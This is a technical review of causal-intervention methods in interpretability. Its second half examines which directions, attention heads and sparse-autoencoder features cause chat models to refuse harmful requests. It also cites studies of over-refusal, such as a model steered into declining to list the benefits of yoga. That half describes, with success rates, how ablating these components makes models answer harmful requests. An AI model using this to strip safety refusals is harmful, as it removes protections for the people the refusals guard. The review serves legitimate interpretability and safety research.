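A 100% reduction brings the average margin to zero, and a larger reduction reverses it. Replacing the whole MLP activation slightly strengthens the right answer, but replacing one direction within it nearly halves the margin. Most of that effect disappears when the disconnected part of the direction is removed, even though replacing that part alone has no effect. The effect of the direction in the residual stream remains under the same kind of test.

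This can happen even if the MLP has learned nothing about names. When the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, they found a direction with an even stronger effect.

They found a similar pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. Learned patches could replace one correct answer with another, such as "Paris" with "Rome", but failed without their disconnected part. This may explain why ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by making a small change to one MLP layer's weights, also works in layers that don't seem to store the fact. In layers 20 to 35, its edits were nearly equivalent to an intervention on one direction, which again relied on a disconnected part.

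### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling these directions illusions. Activations naturally vary in directions that later weights ignore, so even a direction that represents a feature faithfully will usually have a disconnected part.

Their example is $h_3$. The output does not depend on $h_1$, and it also does not change along the direction $(0,-1,2)$, where the contributions of $h_2$ and $h_3$ cancel. Removing both from $h_3$ leaves $(0,0.4,0.2)$. Patching with this vector moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. Although $h_3$ does carry the signal, it loses 80% of its effect, so the test would reject it.

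This result depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. The patching formula requires a length of one, and rescaling the vector brings the output back to 5. Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger, but here it removes the loss. The test still fails after rescaling, because the mixed direction then gives 5 as well. The output depends only on the component along $(0,2,1)$, so the part of any vector that affects it points that way. Without rescaling, the mixed direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as $h_3$. The test therefore doesn't distinguish the two in this network, with or without rescaling.

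Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction in their toy network is artificial, because the mixed direction takes the place of $h_3$ in rotated coordinates. Their GPT-2 evidence is better because patching the whole MLP layer doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates within it, though it does assume that the layer is a meaningful unit, separate from the rest of the network.

Wu and colleagues also regard the GPT-2 result as a failure to find any relevant structure, because the direction flips only 4.2% of predictions. They point out that halving a margin can be trivial, as when a probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. But the change here is substantial. The average margin is about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1 for the right name, and reducing it by 46.7% lowers the odds to about 6.5 to 1.

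Their criticism of the factual experiment is stronger, because each direction came from a single pair of facts and was tested on the same pair. The direction may therefore do no more than insert one answer. The name experiment used new names and sentence templates for testing.

Another possibility is that the MLP contains two subspaces that both encode the name order and normally cancel, and that the patch stops them from cancelling. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely because almost any MLP layer between two communicating components should contain such a direction, and it would be surprising if all those layers took part in the task. Both groups expect these directions to be common but disagree about whether finding one reveals part of the model's mechanism. The whole-layer patch is good evidence that this MLP contributes little to the normal answer, though it can't rule out cancellation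 inside the layer.

### Training objectives inflate learned effects

Even the result for the direction that passed the test is suspicious, because patching that direction reduced the margin by 140.7%, while patching the whole residual stream, which contains it, reduced the margin by 123.6%. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains how a part can have a larger effect than the whole.

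Let $\Delta=h'-h$ be the difference between the two states and $w$ the gradient of the output. To first order, patching the whole state changes the output by $w\cdot\Delta$, and patching along a direction $d$ changes it by $(d\cdot w)(d\cdot\Delta)$. The effects of a full set of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole. One direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the others together push the output back. For a single pair of inputs, the largest effect that any direction can have is

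$$\tfrac12\big(w\cdot\Delta+\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert\big).$$

In the toy network, $\Delta=(4,0,4)$ and $w=(0,2,1)$. Patching the whole state raises the output by 4, from 1 to 5, which is the output for the input that supplied the new value. Patching only the single direction with the largest effect would raise the output by about 8.3, to 9.3. If the objective keeps increasing with the size of the effect, optimizing it would select this direction over $h_3$.

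Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They began with the last state before the output, where patching the whole state exactly reproduces the other input's answer and so gives the true effect. DAS with its usual cross-entropy objective exceeded the true effect in 1,096 of the 1,124 cases where some direction could clearly do so. Its median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times the true effect, depending on the model. They then changed only the objective, to a squared error aimed at the true effect. From the same starting directions, DAS ended a median of 3.0% away from the true effect, so most of the excess comes from the objective.

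In six smaller models, the cross-entropy version of DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. At 4,300 sites, DAS had a significant positive effect but whole-state patching did not, even in combination with another part of the same layer. Most of these effects were small, and the median was 4% of the true total. Keeping later attention patterns at their original values removed 58% of the summed excess over whole-state patching, so learned directions often work by changing where later heads attend.

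This undermines the common practice of ranking methods by score. On CausalGym, a benchmark for locating linguistic features, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as whole-state patching, but the higher score doesn't show that DAS isolated the feature more cleanly.

### What different ablations put in the component's place

Ablating a whole component requires no learned direction, but the replacement value can still create an unusual state. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes *deletion*, which removes information about the input, from *spoofing*, which inserts misleading information.

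In one example, a component tells a model which of two inputs it has received, and each input has a different right answer. Without that information, a sensible prediction would give each answer a probability of one half, for a loss of $\log 2\approx0.69$. If a researcher instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the model becomes certain of the wrong answer and the loss is infinite, even though the component supplied the same information in both cases.

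To keep spoofing to a minimum, Li and Janson replace the component's output with the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\ \mathbb E_x\Big[\mathcal L\big(f(x\mid\text{do}(c\leftarrow a)),\,f(x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $f$ is the model's output and $\mathcal L$ measures how far the altered output is from the original. Optimal ablation starts with $a$ at the mean and adjusts it by gradient descent. Zero ablation and mean ablation also use constants, so neither can do less damage than a perfectly optimised $a$. Resample ablation can't either, because its average damage is an average over constants. Optimal ablation removes the same information as these methods, so any extra damage they do must come from the values they insert.

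They compared the methods on all 156 attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 Small, using the John-and-Mary task. As a reference they used *counterfactual ablation*, which takes the component's value from the same sentence with other names. The effects are KL divergences from the intact model:

| Replacement | State it creates | Average effect | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
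| Zero | May lie outside the component's normal range | 0.058 | 0.59 |
| Mean | May lie between the values that real inputs produce | 0.041 | 0.83 |
| Resample | A real value, which may conflict with the rest of the prompt | 0.056 | 0.83 |
| Counterfactual | A real value that fits most of the prompt | 0.030 | 1 |
| Optimal | Any constant, chosen for least damage | 0.0035 | 0.91 |

Zero ablation produces the component ranking that differs most from that of optimal ablation. It can also rescale the residual stream and overshoot on the dose scale. For the median component, the effect under optimal ablation was 11% of the effect under zero ablation, 18% of the effect under resampling and 33% of the effect under mean ablation.

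For the median component, the effect of optimal ablation was 89% of the effect of counterfactual ablation. But the average effect of counterfactual ablation was about eight times that of optimal ablation, so a small number of components must account for most of the difference. Counterfactual ablation isn't ground truth either, because its replacement values still carry information about the prompt.

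The replacement value can also change how well a circuit appears to perform. With mean, resample or counterfactual ablation, Li and Janson found circuits with fewer edges than the hand-made John-and-Mary circuit and 84–85% less loss. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss. Much of the hand-made circuit's apparent weakness may therefore have come from the values the other methods inserted outside it.

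Corrupting the input raises the same problem. Causal tracing adds random noise to the subject of a factual prompt, then restores one part of the network at a time. When an optimised constant replaced the subject in GPT-2 XL, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the answer's probability. With noise, no group of five attention layers at that token recovered more than 20.2%. Groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 7.0% with noise and 1.7% with the constant, so noise made the important layers stand out less.

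The constant chosen by optimal ablation may be a value that the model never produces. The method also doesn't remove self-repair. If some replacement for a name mover made the backup heads compensate especially well, optimal ablation would favour it. The result shows how well the rest of the model can perform without the component's information, which may be much better than the component's normal contribution suggests.

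The choice of loss also matters. Li and Janson compare the altered model with the original one, so an ablation can never score better than the intact model. *MIB* minimises the ordinary language-modelling loss on the task. If a component opposes the right answer, replacing it with the constant that minimises this loss can improve on the intact model.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examines how common unnatural states are. It tests three methods on language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and DAS. All three produced activations further from the natural distribution than a natural comparison sample. This shows that divergence is widespread across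 methods, but not how often it leads to a wrong conclusion.

They also proved that divergence is hard to avoid when patching individual neurons. Suppose the natural states of two neurons fill a disc of radius $r$ around zero. Combining the first coordinate of $(r,0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0,r)$ gives $(r,r)$, which is outside the disc, about $1.41r$ from its centre. Some patch will produce a state outside the natural set unless every combination of the neurons' natural values is also in that set.

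Divergence is *harmless* if it doesn't affect the computation being studied, and *pernicious* if it changes how the model reaches its answer. Grant and colleagues stress that which label applies depends on the claim being made. In the toy network, the patched state $(3,2,1)$ gives the same output as the natural state $(5,0,5)$, so the difference is harmless to a claim about the output as a whole, but not to a claim about which hidden unit carried the signal.

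They illustrate the pernicious kind with three ReLU units whose total is positive for class A and zero for class B. One natural class-A state activates only the first unit, and the other activates only the second. The third unit is inactive in every natural state. Adding the average difference between the classes to each class-B state changes its class to A. In one of the resulting states, the third unit supplies the entire score of 0.5. In the other, the first unit supplies 0.25, as it does for a natural class-A state.

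They suggest projecting patched states back onto the natural region of the intended class. In this example, both patched states project to the average of the two class-A states. An average of natural states doesn't necessarily behave like a natural state, and this one scores zero. The check therefore rejects the patch that worked through the third unit, but it also rejects the one that worked through the first.

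A patch can also cause a *dormant behavioural change*, which appears only in some contexts. In an extended version of the example, the patched state gives class A until a separate context value passes 0.75, and then gives a third class, C. With the weights used in the example, no unpatched state gives C until the context value passes 1.25. A researcher who tested only context values below 0.75 would miss the change.

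To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to the DAS objective:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{DAS}}+\epsilon\Big(\tfrac12\lVert\hat h-h_{\text{CL}}\rVert^2-\tfrac12\cos(\hat h,h_{\text{CL}})\Big).$$

Here $\hat h$ is the patched activation and $h_{\text{CL}}$ is the average natural activation on inputs that already have the intended feature values. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a small $\epsilon$ reduced divergence without lowering accuracy. In a synthetic task, a version of the penalty used alone reduced divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned directions transferred better to new classes. But the penalty reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence, and a state close to the natural ones can still activate an unused path.

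### Detecting the wrong mechanism

Nobody knows for certain which mechanism an intervention uses in an ordinary language model. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) therefore planted unused pathways in four models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5-7B. They set each pathway's threshold just above the highest value that any benchmark prompt produced, so the pathways were inactive on all those prompts but an intervention could activate them. Switching the pathways off showed which successful interventions depended on them.

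The tasks were subject–verb agreement and choosing between "he" and "she". The table gives each detector's ROC-AUC for ranking wrong-mechanism successes above genuine ones, across models and tasks:

| Detector | Some neurons leave their natural range | Every neuron stays in range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the nearest natural activation at the patched site | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Limit later neurons to their natural range | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
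| Also project later activations onto nearby natural ones | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance at the patched site is often worse than chance. Liu and Chen suggest this may be because a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the model's decision, whereas a genuine success often needs a larger change.

Their own detector works further downstream. It limits each later MLP neuron to the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the margin disappears. This works well when the pathway pushes individual neurons out of range, but it is unreliable when each neuron stays in range and only the combination is unusual. Limiting neurons may also trigger self-repair, which would distort the measured drop in margin.

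DAS's optimisation favoured the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, pathways that pushed neurons out of range supplied most of the margin in 81–100% of DAS's successes. In GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in later layers reduced this share from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty helped much less when the researchers barred DAS from the directions that carried the real signal. DAS still succeeded on 17–41% of examples, and at least 92% of those successes used the planted pathways.

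In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes from standard interventions relied heavily on neurons outside their natural range. The exception was a restricted form of DAS in Qwen2.5-7B, where 49 of 154 successes on subject–verb agreement relied heavily on such neurons. These results don't rule out successes that use the wrong mechanism while keeping neurons within their natural range. In a control with planted pathways, the same check caught at most 2.6% of those successes, compared with 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes in which neurons left their range.

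### What an unnatural state can still show

One defence of these interventions is that they leave the model's weights unchanged, so whatever the model does from an unusual state is something it is able to do. This is a good defence when the question is whether changing an activation can control the output. Liu and Chen accept that unused pathways may not matter for claims about control, and Makelov and colleagues accept using such pathways in fact editing, where changing the model is the purpose. A successful edit shows that changing a layer's activations can change the answer, but not that the layer stores the fact.

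The reply doesn't help with questions about ordinary operation, such as which component produces an answer or how much it contributes, because the model might never use the pathway that the intervention activated. It also doesn't establish whether any prompt could put the model in the state that the intervention created.

Even a claim about ability needs care if the researcher trained the intervention. A direction fitted to one pair of facts may itself encode the answer, and the random-weight experiment shows that a patch can succeed in an untrained layer. The evidence also covers only the contexts tested, because a change that has no effect in those contexts may affect the output in others.

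### Checks to run

These checks are most useful for a claim about how the model normally works:

- Patch the whole state at the same site and report the learned effect relative to it. If the learned patch works and the whole-state patch doesn't, Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend patching the site together with another region of its layer and measuring how much of the learned effect remains when later attention can't change.
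- Train the direction again with an objective aimed at the true effect instead of the largest one. A large drop means that much of the original effect came from the objective.
- Remove the part of the direction that later weights ignore, and state whether the remaining vector was rescaled to length one. This is informative in a wide layer, but it couldn't separate the real direction from the mixed one in the three-unit network.
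- Prefer the residual stream to the inside of an MLP layer, as Makelov and colleagues advise. Test on new names and templates, and repeat the search with random weights.
- For ablations, compare at least two replacement values, including one from a matched prompt where possible. If the ranking changes, report both rankings.
- Limit later neurons to their natural ranges and see whether the effect survives. Plant a known pathway first to find out what this check can detect, since a small distance at the patched site is no reassurance.
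- Repeat the intervention in varied contexts, and look at the whole output as well as the margin between two chosen answers.

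## What causes a refusal: a direction, heads and features compared

Chat models usually decline harmful requests, often with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". Researchers have attributed this behaviour to one direction in the residual stream, between one and three attention heads, and sets of learned features ranging from a few to thousands. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they changed, what they replaced it with and how they identified refusals.

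### A single direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the residual stream over a set of harmful requests and over a set of harmless ones. The *refusal direction* is the difference between the two averages:

$$r=\bar x_{\text{harmful}}-\bar x_{\text{harmless}} .$$

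They calculated this difference at many places in the network and kept the one that did best in a preliminary test. When they removed the residual stream's component along $r$, the models refused far fewer of 100 harmful requests. When they added $r$ during harmless requests, the models refused those requests. They concluded that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal.

How necessary the direction is for refusal depends on the model and the context. On another benchmark, with the direction removed, Llama-2 70B gave harmful answers to between 4% and 63% of requests, depending on the system prompt. For Qwen 7B, the figure varied only between 75% and 79%.

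Unlike the ablations in earlier sections, this removal applies throughout the network. If a later layer writes the signal again, the intervention deletes it again, so backup heads can't restore it along $r$. The test avoids one common cause of false negatives, but it doesn't show which components write the signal.

The replacement value matters here too. Like other zero ablations, setting the signal along $r$ to zero can make it weaker than it is for any ordinary harmless request, and some of the effect may come from that.

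The addition experiment is ambiguous in a different way. With $r$ added, one model refused to list the benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Since $r$ comes from comparing harmful with harmless requests, it may represent both the judgement that a request is harmful and the decision to refuse.

Together, the two experiments support the claim that a signal along this direction causes most refusals of harmful requests in the models and contexts where removing the signal stops them.

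### Many directions that work

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of taking averages. They trained the directions to produce the same two effects and penalised changes to the answers to harmless requests. In the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found *cones* of up to five dimensions, where a cone is the set of all weighted sums of a few perpendicular directions, with no negative weights. Directions throughout the cone affected refusal, although the weakest ones became less effective as the number of dimensions grew.

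They take this as evidence against a single refusal direction, but a cone can exist even if the network makes one decision from one sum. Suppose a model refuses when $x_1+x_2$ is above 4, and a harmful request produces $x_1=x_2=3$. Removing either signal lowers the sum from 6 to 3 and stops the refusal. Removing the direction at an angle $\theta$ between the two lowers the sum by

$$3\,(1+\sin 2\theta),$$

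which is at least 3 for every angle from 0° to 90°. Every direction in this two-dimensional cone therefore stops the refusal, even though the only thing that matters is the sum.

Wollschläger and colleagues also tested whether their directions act independently. They began with a direction at right angles to the averaged one and found that removing either weakened the other in later layers. This is possible because right angles only guarantee that removing one direction leaves the other unchanged at that point in the network, and a later layer can still use the first to produce the second.

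They therefore introduced a stricter criterion, *representational independence*. Two directions are representationally independent if removing one doesn't change the cosine similarity between the activations and the other at any layer. They found several directions that roughly met this criterion and still affected refusal more than random directions did. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions together stopped more refusals, and removing four or more had a larger effect than removing the averaged direction. Combining averaged directions from different layers didn't produce a similar gain.

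This is good evidence for several separate signals, but not for several separate decisions. The two signals in the toy example are also independent. If the threshold varied between requests, removing both signals would stop more refusals than removing one.

Because gradient descent found these directions, they could work through a path that the model doesn't normally use, as in the previous section. To test this, Wollschläger and colleagues searched for inputs that would weaken one of the independent directions. They found such inputs, which produced harmful answers 36% of the time. Ordinary text can therefore change this signal. But the search also rewarded harmful answers directly, so it doesn't establish that the weaker signal caused them. The work as a whole supports the claim that several separable signals each help to cause refusals.

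### Different reasons for refusing

A model may also decline because a request is incomplete or beyond its abilities. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated averaged directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models. Most pairs of directions had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, so they were related but clearly distinct.

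Adding almost any of these directions made the models refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests. The directions looked interchangeable, and the main difference was how the models phrased their refusals. There was at least one exception, in Qwen-7B, where adding the direction for incomplete requests left the refusal rate unchanged at 50%. Most of the other rates were close to 100%, where differences in strength no longer show, so their similarity is limited evidence that the directions are interchangeable.

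Removing the directions gave a different picture:

| Refusals that stopped | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| After removing one category's direction | 0–14% | 14–39% | 1–74% |
| After removing a direction from all categories mixed | 81% | 70% | 87% |

This resembles the OR gate from the opening section, since each signal can trigger a refusal by itself. A researcher who only added directions would miss the differences between them, and one who only removed one category's direction at a time would underestimate how much the directions share.

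The mixed direction is a single direction, so these results don't contradict Arditi and colleagues as directly as the paper's title suggests. The results show that it matters which examples are averaged. If 11 directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with one another, their average has a similarity of 0.74 with each. Removing the average therefore removes more of each signal than removing another category's direction would.

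Joad and colleagues write that refusals of harmful content collapse when they remove the direction for safety refusals, which is hard to reconcile with their own figures. In the comparison above, intervening on that direction stopped only 2% of refusals in Gemma, 13% in Qwen and 14% in Llama. The test included other kinds of refusal, but that would explain such low numbers only if safety refusals were a small part of the test.

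They describe their interventions as tests of relevance, not as proof that a direction mediates refusal. Still, the removal results support the claim that a signal shared by many kinds of refusal causes most of them. For a single category's direction, the addition results support only the claim that strengthening this signal can cause a refusal.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, more carefully compared two reasons for refusing. They wrote 213 sets of four matched questions. In each set, one question asks for something the model can't know, another asks for something it shouldn't provide, and each of these is paired with an acceptable question on the same topic. For each reason, they measured the average shift in activations from acceptable to refused questions. Across six models, the two shifts had a cosine similarity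 of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar.

Son and colleagues then split each shift into a common part and a part specific to its type. The common part had a length of 0.92 to 0.95, compared with 1 for the whole shift. This isn't additional evidence, because two vectors of length one with cosine similarity $c$ always have a common part of length

$$\sqrt{(1+c)/2},$$

which gives 0.92 for $c=0.70$ and 0.95 for $c=0.79$.

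Son and colleagues also trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads activations, to recognise one type of refusal and tested it on the other. Probes trained on safety refusals recognised knowledge refusals with 80–86% accuracy, but probes trained on knowledge refusals recognised safety refusals with only 58–63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Features specific to each type appeared mainly in later layers. They conclude that the model first determines that it will refuse and then specifies why.

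These comparisons support the claim that refusals for two different reasons share a signal. They don't by themselves establish that the signal causes either kind of refusal, because a probe can detect a signal that has no effect on the answer.

### A few heads or no single head

In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) reported that ablating a single head, chosen separately for each request, raised the share of harmful requests that Llama-2-7b-chat answered from 4% to 64%. When they ablated each of the model's 1,024 heads in turn, most had a negligible effect.

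These large effects came from an ablation that makes a head attend equally to every earlier token. The head still writes to the residual stream, but it writes an average over the text instead of information from the tokens it would normally select. Zhou and colleagues also tried reducing a head's output to almost nothing, which is close to zero ablation. The results differed sharply for heads chosen over a whole dataset:

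| Ablation of one to five heads in Llama-2-7b-chat | Change in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Attention spread equally | +58 to +72 percentage points |
| Output scaled to almost nothing | −1 to +3 percentage points |

If refusal depended on what such a head normally writes, removing its output should also stop refusals. One explanation for the difference is that the averaged output gives later layers false information, for example that a harmful request is ordinary, which Li and Janson would call spoofing rather than deletion. Another is that later heads make up for a missing output but not for one that is present and uninformative. Zhou and colleagues favour redundancy as the reason some heads look unimportant when their output is scaled down.

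The two ablations also produced very different rankings, with little overlap between their ten highest-scoring heads. The table may therefore compare different heads as well as different replacement values. When the researchers chose heads separately for each request, scaling down three to five of them did have a substantial effect of 24 to 45 percentage points.

Another experiment replaced the chat model's attention weights with those of the base model, from before safety training. The chat model remained almost as safe. The attention that refusal relies on therefore seems to come largely from pretraining. These heads may provide general information about the request that later layers need to refuse it.

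The results support the claim that disrupting this head's attention causes the model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. Scaling down the head's output had almost no effect, which is evidence against the simpler claim that the head causes the refusal.

In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) set heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B to zero, counted refusals by their wording, and found that no single head was necessary for refusal.

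The evidence doesn't yet show that self-repair explains the contrast. The studies use models of different families and sizes, and they score answers differently. Their ablations also differ, since one large effect comes from spreading attention equally and the null result comes from zeroing. The ablation most similar to zeroing, in which Zhou and colleagues nearly zeroed heads, also had little effect. Self-repair might explain why both effects are small. Testing that would require measuring whether later heads contribute more to refusal after the ablation, and whether refusals stop when those heads can't respond to it.

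Patching has also had only small effects. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), a study of models that wrongly decline harmless tasks, replaced single heads' outputs with their values on prompts that the model accepts. Even the strongest heads changed only 3 of 49 wrongful refusals into answers, and none of the 15 heads tested changed any of 10 refusals of harmful requests. However, a head that worked a quarter of the time would still have about a 6% chance of failing on all 10 requests.

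These patches changed only the last position of the prompt, so they could miss a head that acts at an earlier position. They are evidence against a single head at the last position deciding the refusal, but they don't rule out a group of heads doing so.

### What writes the signal

Another approach measures how much each component writes along the refusal direction. This is a direct effect on the signal, so later compensation can't hide it. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that, in one model, the leading head accounted for about 12% of the heads' refusal-specific contribution. The top ten heads accounted for 45%, and the top 67 for 80%. MLP layers supplied 38% of everything written along the direction at the point of decision.

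The 45% seems to be a sum of absolute sizes, because the total only comes out right if the one top-ten head that writes against refusal is counted as positive. If it were counted as negative, the top ten would reach about 40%. Either figure supports the claim that these heads write much of the signal along the refusal direction, but neither shows whether any of them changes the model's answer.

In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) removed the refusal direction only from the outputs of selected attention and MLP layers, leaving the rest of each output in place. They looked for a small set of layers where this would have the same effect on refusal as removing the direction from the whole residual stream at one point.

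| Model | Share of upstream components in the set | Share of the full effect | Harmful answers when only the rest were changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 48% | 88% | 1.6% |
| Phi-4-Mini | 38% | 97% | 3.3% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 29% | 101% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 28% | 91% | 34.6% |

Changing only the components outside the set had almost no effect in Gemma and Phi. It had some effect in Mistral and Qwen, which suggests that the signal is more redundant in those models.

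Siu and colleagues call the sets "sufficient" in the sense that they are enough to reproduce the intervention. The experiment doesn't show that these components could produce a refusal by themselves. It is a joint ablation of part of each component's output, and it supports the claim that what these components jointly write along the refusal direction causes most of the refusals that the direction controls.

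Their search removed components from the set one at a time, and the order could affect the outcome. However, a core of 8 to 12 components remained when they broke ties differently, and the results held on requests they hadn't used in the search. The sets contain only 10 to 13 components, but each component is a whole attention layer or a whole MLP layer.

Which type of component matters also depends on the measure. Attention layers contributed most of the difference between harmful and harmless requests, and some MLP layers acted against refusal. But the four sets contain 32 MLP layers and only 13 attention layers. So the components that best distinguish harmful requests aren't always the ones from which the signal has to be removed.

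Some heads respond to the outputs of other heads. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) separates *detection heads*, which react to harmful content, from *refusal heads*, which write along the refusal direction. The study swapped the detection heads' outputs between harmful and neutral prompts in six models and measured the effect on the refusal heads' contribution. In five of the models, inserting outputs from neutral prompts into harmful ones closed 20–35% of the gap in that contribution between the two kinds of prompt. The reverse swap closed 39–71%.

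In a linear network the two percentages would be equal. The difference is consistent with partial redundancy, where detection heads can activate refusal heads, but other sources keep the refusal heads active when the detection heads are inactive. The experiment measured the refusal heads' contribution rather than the final answer, so it supports the claim that detection heads cause part of the refusal heads' activity.

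Heads can also oppose refusal. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) ablated heads in reasoning models one at a time to find those that suppress refusal. Removing a small share of these heads together brought harmful outputs below 10%. The paper names self-repair as a limit of this approach, since a head that suppresses refusal may look unimportant if another takes over when it is removed. The joint result supports the claim that these heads cause some failures to refuse.

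### Sparse-autoencoder features

A single direction can mix several concepts, such as harmfulness and the wording of an apology. Researchers use *sparse autoencoders* to separate them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few of them at a time:

$$h=\sum_j z_j\,d_j+\text{error}.$$

Each $d_j$ is the direction of one *feature*, and $z_j$ is how active the feature is on the input. Most of the $z_j$ are zero. Ablating feature $j$ subtracts $z_jd_j$ from the activation, so ablating an inactive feature leaves the activation unchanged.

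Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, used features to separate harmfulness from refusal in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They looked for features that affected refusal across seven categories of harm. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama mattered in every category, while others mattered only in some. Changing the shared features affected refusals much more than changing the category-specific ones, even within the latter's own category.

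The harm features act earlier. Suppressing them reduced the activity of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, compared with 5% and 19% for random features. The probability that the answer would start with "I", as most refusals do, fell by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama. These results support the view that harm features activate refusal features, which then help cause the refusal. A single averaged direction can't show this sequence because it combines both steps.

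Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, looked for features that remain inactive until others are removed. For each of 861 harmful requests, they searched for features whose joint ablation would turn a refusal into an answer. Across all requests, they found 110 features in Llama-3.1-8B and 2,538 in Gemma-2-2B. Ablating random active features almost never had this effect.

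Many of the features, including 77 in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma, had been inactive on the requests for which the search had selected them. Prakash and colleagues repeated the joint ablation without ablating these inactive features. Llama then answered 372 requests instead of about 600, and Gemma answered 103 instead of about 280. Ablating the inactive features evidently had an effect once the others were ablated.

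They regard compensation as the only plausible explanation. In their view, ablating the active features causes inactive ones to become active and preserve the refusal, as in the Hydra effect. The experiment suits this conclusion because it tests what a feature adds after others have been removed. But this interpretation is less certain because of where the features became active.

In Llama, 74% of the silent features became active on the fixed tokens that surround a request. Nearly all of those did so on the first token, which is the same for every text. Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the state at the first token can't depend on the request. A feature that becomes active there must be responding to the ablation at that token, not to the loss of a signal about the request's harmfulness.

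Such a change could still affect refusal, since every later token can attend to the first one. When Prakash and colleagues increased these features on the first token in Gemma, the model began to refuse harmless requests. The same change in Llama produced only fragments such as repeated "no". Yeo and colleagues studied the same two models but left out the first token because it has abnormally large activations, which they found uninformative.

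In Gemma, only 16% of the activity was on the first token, so ordinary compensation is more plausible there. For both models, the result supports the claim that these features help maintain the refusal after the others are removed, but not that they cause it in the intact model, where they are inactive on the request.

The counts for the same model, seven shared features and 2,538 features, differ mostly because the researchers counted different things. Yeo and colleagues counted features that mattered in every category of harm, while Prakash and colleagues combined the features found for hundreds of separate requests. The features also depend on the autoencoder. Prakash and colleagues cite a finding that two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features.

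Activity alone is a poor guide to a feature's role. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a feature associated with apologetic words that is active on 97% of refusals. Strengthening it never produced an apologetic opening, so the evidence supports only the claim that it accompanies refusals. Another feature, strengthened by comparable amounts, controlled the refusal's first word, which supports the claim that it causes that word. The autoencoder captured only half of the variance in the activations, so its dictionary may have missed other parts of the mechanism.

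### How scoring changes the answer

All these claims depend on what counts as a refusal. Arditi and colleagues used two scores, one based on typical refusal phrases and one from a classifier that labels answers as harmful or not. They noted that phrase matching doesn't measure whether an answer is coherent or contains harmful content. It will therefore count a refusal as stopped when an intervention makes the model produce nonsense or decline in unusual words.

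Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, show how much this can matter. In Gemma-2-9B, they ablated one group of 250 features that respond to harmful requests and another that responds to questions about the model itself, such as its hidden instructions. They scored the answers by the phrases they contained and had another language model rate compliance from 0 to 5. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) ablated 0.1% of MLP activations in four Llama and four Qwen models, then scored the answers by both refusal rate and a rubric for harmfulness.

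| Ablation | Refusal rate | Judged content |
|---|---|---|
| Harm features, on harmful requests | 100% → 55% | Compliance up 0.85 out of 5 |
| Self-reference features, on questions about the model | 100% → 35% | Compliance up 0.20 out of 5 |
| MLP activations, four Llama models | Down 54 points on average | Score up 6% |
| MLP activations, four Qwen models | Down 67 points on average | Score up 31% |

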